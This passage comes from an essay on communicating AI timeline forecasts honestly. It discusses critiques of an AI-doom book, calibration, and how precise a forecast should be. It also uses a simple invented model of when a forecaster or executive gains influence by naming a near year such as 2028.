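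Critics of the book mostly accept that its authors are sincere but dispute the claim itself. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, by a reviewer who agrees with about half of the book, concludes that it proves much less than its authors claim. According to a Lawfare review, the book does not settle questions such as how hard it is to align AI with human aims and whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

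Neel Nanda made a practical objection in the comments on *The title is reasonable*, a post defending the book. He read the book as claiming a risk above 98%, which he thought almost impossible to defend on a subject so poorly understood. A risk above 20% seemed highly defensible to him, and enough to justify many of the same conclusions. He thought the authors had given thoughtful readers an easy target by claiming more than they needed to. He didn't accuse them of dishonesty, and thought the book probably did more good than harm.

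Soares replied to another commenter that he does allow some chance of survival. He considers it fair to say "everyone dies" because he thinks survival is very unlikely, and because he counts some strange outcomes as death, such as an AI keeping altered descendants of humanity the way people keep dogs descended from wolves. He argued that adding such exceptions to a title would only confuse people. The title therefore leaves out a few percentage points of doubt, even though the claim is sincere.

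A sincere speaker isn't lying, but she may still be unreliable. The trivia experiments showed that people's honest intervals are usually much too narrow, and a strong feeling of certainty is often part of the problem. In the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), Shariatmadari recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone can be overconfident, a serial prophet of doom, and still be right.

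On John's account, a scientist speaking as a scientist should be judged by whether her claim meets her field's public standards, whatever she privately believes. A creationist geologist speaks properly when he reports the accepted age of the rocks. A climate scientist who is privately sure that things are worse than the reviewed evidence shows should not present that belief as a finding. AI forecasting has no agreed standard of this kind, so nobody can give a date on the field's behalf. A researcher who is 95% sure can still say "I believe this, and most of my colleagues don't", which is honest about both her confidence and her colleagues' disagreement.

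### No more precision than the evidence supports

People who favour wide forecasts usually argue that giving a single year misleads the public. Ord adds that it misleads the forecaster, because someone who plans as if AI will arrive in her median year can't hedge against an early arrival or take advantage of a late one.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's models proposed a stricter rule, that forecasters should not state a distribution significantly more precise than seems justified. If a modeller finds no good reason to choose between a median of 40 and a median of 50 for some quantity, then under this rule she would report every median from 40 to 50. The rule doesn't excuse complete vagueness, because someone choosing between 2030 and 2060 as a median for AGI may have good reason to reject 2060, even if she can't choose between 2030 and 2033.

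One respondent agreed that nobody can set such quantities exactly, but argued that a model with definite numbers shows its author's reasoning better than a verbal description. The commenter answered that she could show her reasoning with imprecise numbers too.

The rule is sound for a technical report but awkward in public. A speaker who says "My median is somewhere between 2030 and 2035" is describing how unsure she is about the midpoint of her forecast. Nearly everyone would hear a prediction that AI will arrive in those five years, which is far narrower than her actual forecast. In conversation she would do better to round, for example to "about even odds by the early 2030s", and save her uncertainty about the median for the written version. Rounding also avoids the false exactness of a figure such as 63%.

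A forecaster can also dodge the question by giving a wide range. If she says "between next year and the end of the century", almost no outcome would prove her wrong, and if she privately gives 60% to the next ten years, she has hidden something her listener needed. Holding back a justified claim can mislead people about the evidence as much as overstating it.

### Declining to name a date

The leader of PauseAI US thinks people in AI safety talk far too much about timelines. She complains that they treat each new forecast like a move in a game, and that some abandon good projects that would have been most useful in 2029 to look for quicker ones that turn out worse. She would rather they chose work that makes sense whatever the date. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint, writing that people trade their timelines "as if they were astrological signs".

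Declining to give a forecast has advantages. It can't lead to a headline with a year in it, and it keeps attention on measures that are worth taking anyway. Some experts also decline because they feel that even stating how uncertain they are would convey more precision than they have. Baruch Fischhoff, who studies decision-making, discusses this feeling in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He sympathises with it but thinks it fails the people who have to decide. If a forecaster withholds "somewhere between 10% and 40%" because it seems too exact, a minister has to guess, and could guess 0% or 90%.

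Refusing to answer also hurts an expert's reputation somewhat. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, point out that nobody can know some things in advance, such as who will win a close election. But incompetent experts are more likely than competent ones to lack an answer, so an audience that hears "I don't know" will reasonably think a little less of the speaker. Competent experts therefore have a reason to bluff. One remedy is to explain why nobody could know, as O'Brien did with herd immunity.

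People who speak in public about AI also find it difficult to reveal nothing about their timelines. When Yudkowsky said he had only ever said "I don't know" about dates, another participant in the discussion disagreed. Yudkowsky had made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about 2030, had posted that young children might not live to see kindergarten, and had attacked people who expected AI around 2050 much more often than those who expected it almost at once. The participant inferred that Yudkowsky's median was 2028 to 2030, and thought this forecast was perfectly acceptable but that leaving it unstated was unfair, because nobody could score it against the explicit forecasts Yudkowsky had criticised.

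In his 1988 editorial, Schneider wrote that scientists who avoided publicity because they found it distasteful were leaving others to describe the science, sometimes in ways the scientists would dislike, and would be partly to blame for the result. In AI, those others include company executives and people who readily forecast a specific year.

### When naming 2028 pays

A simple model with invented numbers can show when a forecaster who cares only about her own influence would gain by narrowing her forecast. She gives a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. If she describes her forecast honestly, her influence is worth 1 now and 2 later, because the later influence lasts longer. If she says "2028", her influence now rises to 1.5, but there is a 70% chance that the date passes without the event, in which case she loses a share c of her later influence.

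Her total influence is:

- 1 + 2 = 3, if she is honest
- 1.5 + 2 − (0.7 × 2 × c) = 3.5 − 1.4c, if she narrows

She gains by narrowing only if 1.4c is less than 0.5, so c must be below about 0.36. Self-interest alone is reason enough for her to stay honest if a missed date would reduce her later influence by half, but she gains by saying "2028" if it would reduce that influence by only a tenth.

The result is the same even if AI arrives by 2028 and she has no later influence worth counting, because she would lose that influence whichever answer she gave. Other changes to the assumptions matter more.

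| Assumption changed | Narrowing pays if c is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Being right raises her later influence by half | 0.57 |
| Naming the year raises her influence now only to 1.1 | 0.07 |
| An honest "three in ten by 2028" raises it to 1.3 | 0.14 |

The experiments on dates and public opinion give some reason to expect a small gain in influence from naming a near year, at least among the general public. Reporters and podcast hosts may respond more strongly.

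The honest alternative is the most important of these changes. Defenders of narrowing usually compare it with a dull statement of uncertainty, but a forecaster can also say there is nearly a one in three chance of AI transforming the world before the next presidential term begins. That is vivid, consistent with what she believes, and hard to refute in 2029. If it gets most of the attention that "2028" would have, narrowing gains her little and exposes her to the full loss later. The risk is that a reporter drops the "one in three" and she is blamed for a claim she didn't make.

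The result also depends on the value of later influence. If it were worth 0.7 instead of 2, she would gain on balance by naming 2028, even if she lost all of it when the forecast missed. Some people argue this way because they think the decisions that matter will come in the next two years. But she thinks there is a 70% chance that transformative AI comes later than that, so in most of the futures she expects, she would lose her audience before the important decisions were made.

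Nobody has measured c. Kokotajlo has kept a large audience after changing his forecast date several times, which suggests that c can be low, but he publishes his full distributions and explains his revisions. A forecaster who gave only a single year and hid the rest of their distribution might lose much more of their audience after a revision.

### Losses that fall on other people

So far only the forecaster has lost influence for her mistake, but Ord warns that her colleagues may lose influence too. If they together lose as much as she does, narrowing benefits the group only if c is below 0.18, though it still benefits her personally up to 0.36. At c = 0.25, for example, she gains a net 0.15, her colleagues lose 0.35, and the group is 0.2 worse off.

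This gives each forecaster a reason to narrow her forecast even when all of them would be better off if nobody did. Yudkowsky made a version of this complaint about *AI 2027*, saying its short-term gains came at the expense of "more cooperative actors". Colleagues who gave wide forecasts lose the most, because they got less attention at the start and then share the blame for a date they never named. A forecaster can reduce the harm by making clear that she speaks only for herself and by quoting colleagues who disagree, which few people do when trying to persuade.

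The heads of AI companies also have a business reason to forecast a near date, because it can attract investors and help recruit staff who want to be present for something historic. In January 2025, when Amodei gave 2026–2027 as the most likely date, he wrote in the same sentence that it would require "millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars (at least)". A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that a company can also use early dates to argue that a responsible developer should be at the frontier, and then push the frontier forward.

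If naming 2028 raises an executive's current influence from 1 to 2.5 because investors respond to it, the model's break-even value of c is 1.07. That is more than he has to lose, so he gains by naming the year however badly a miss would hurt him. An executive's near date is therefore weak evidence of what he privately believes, since he would have reason to name it even if he thought it fairly unlikely.

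A commercial motive doesn't make a forecast false or dishonest. John allows that scientists may speak to gain money or fame, provided that what they say is well established. Company leaders' recent forecasts were more accurate than those of academic experts and superforecasters. Executives also see unreleased models, evidence that outsiders lack. And a company that fears regulation has a motive to forecast a later date.
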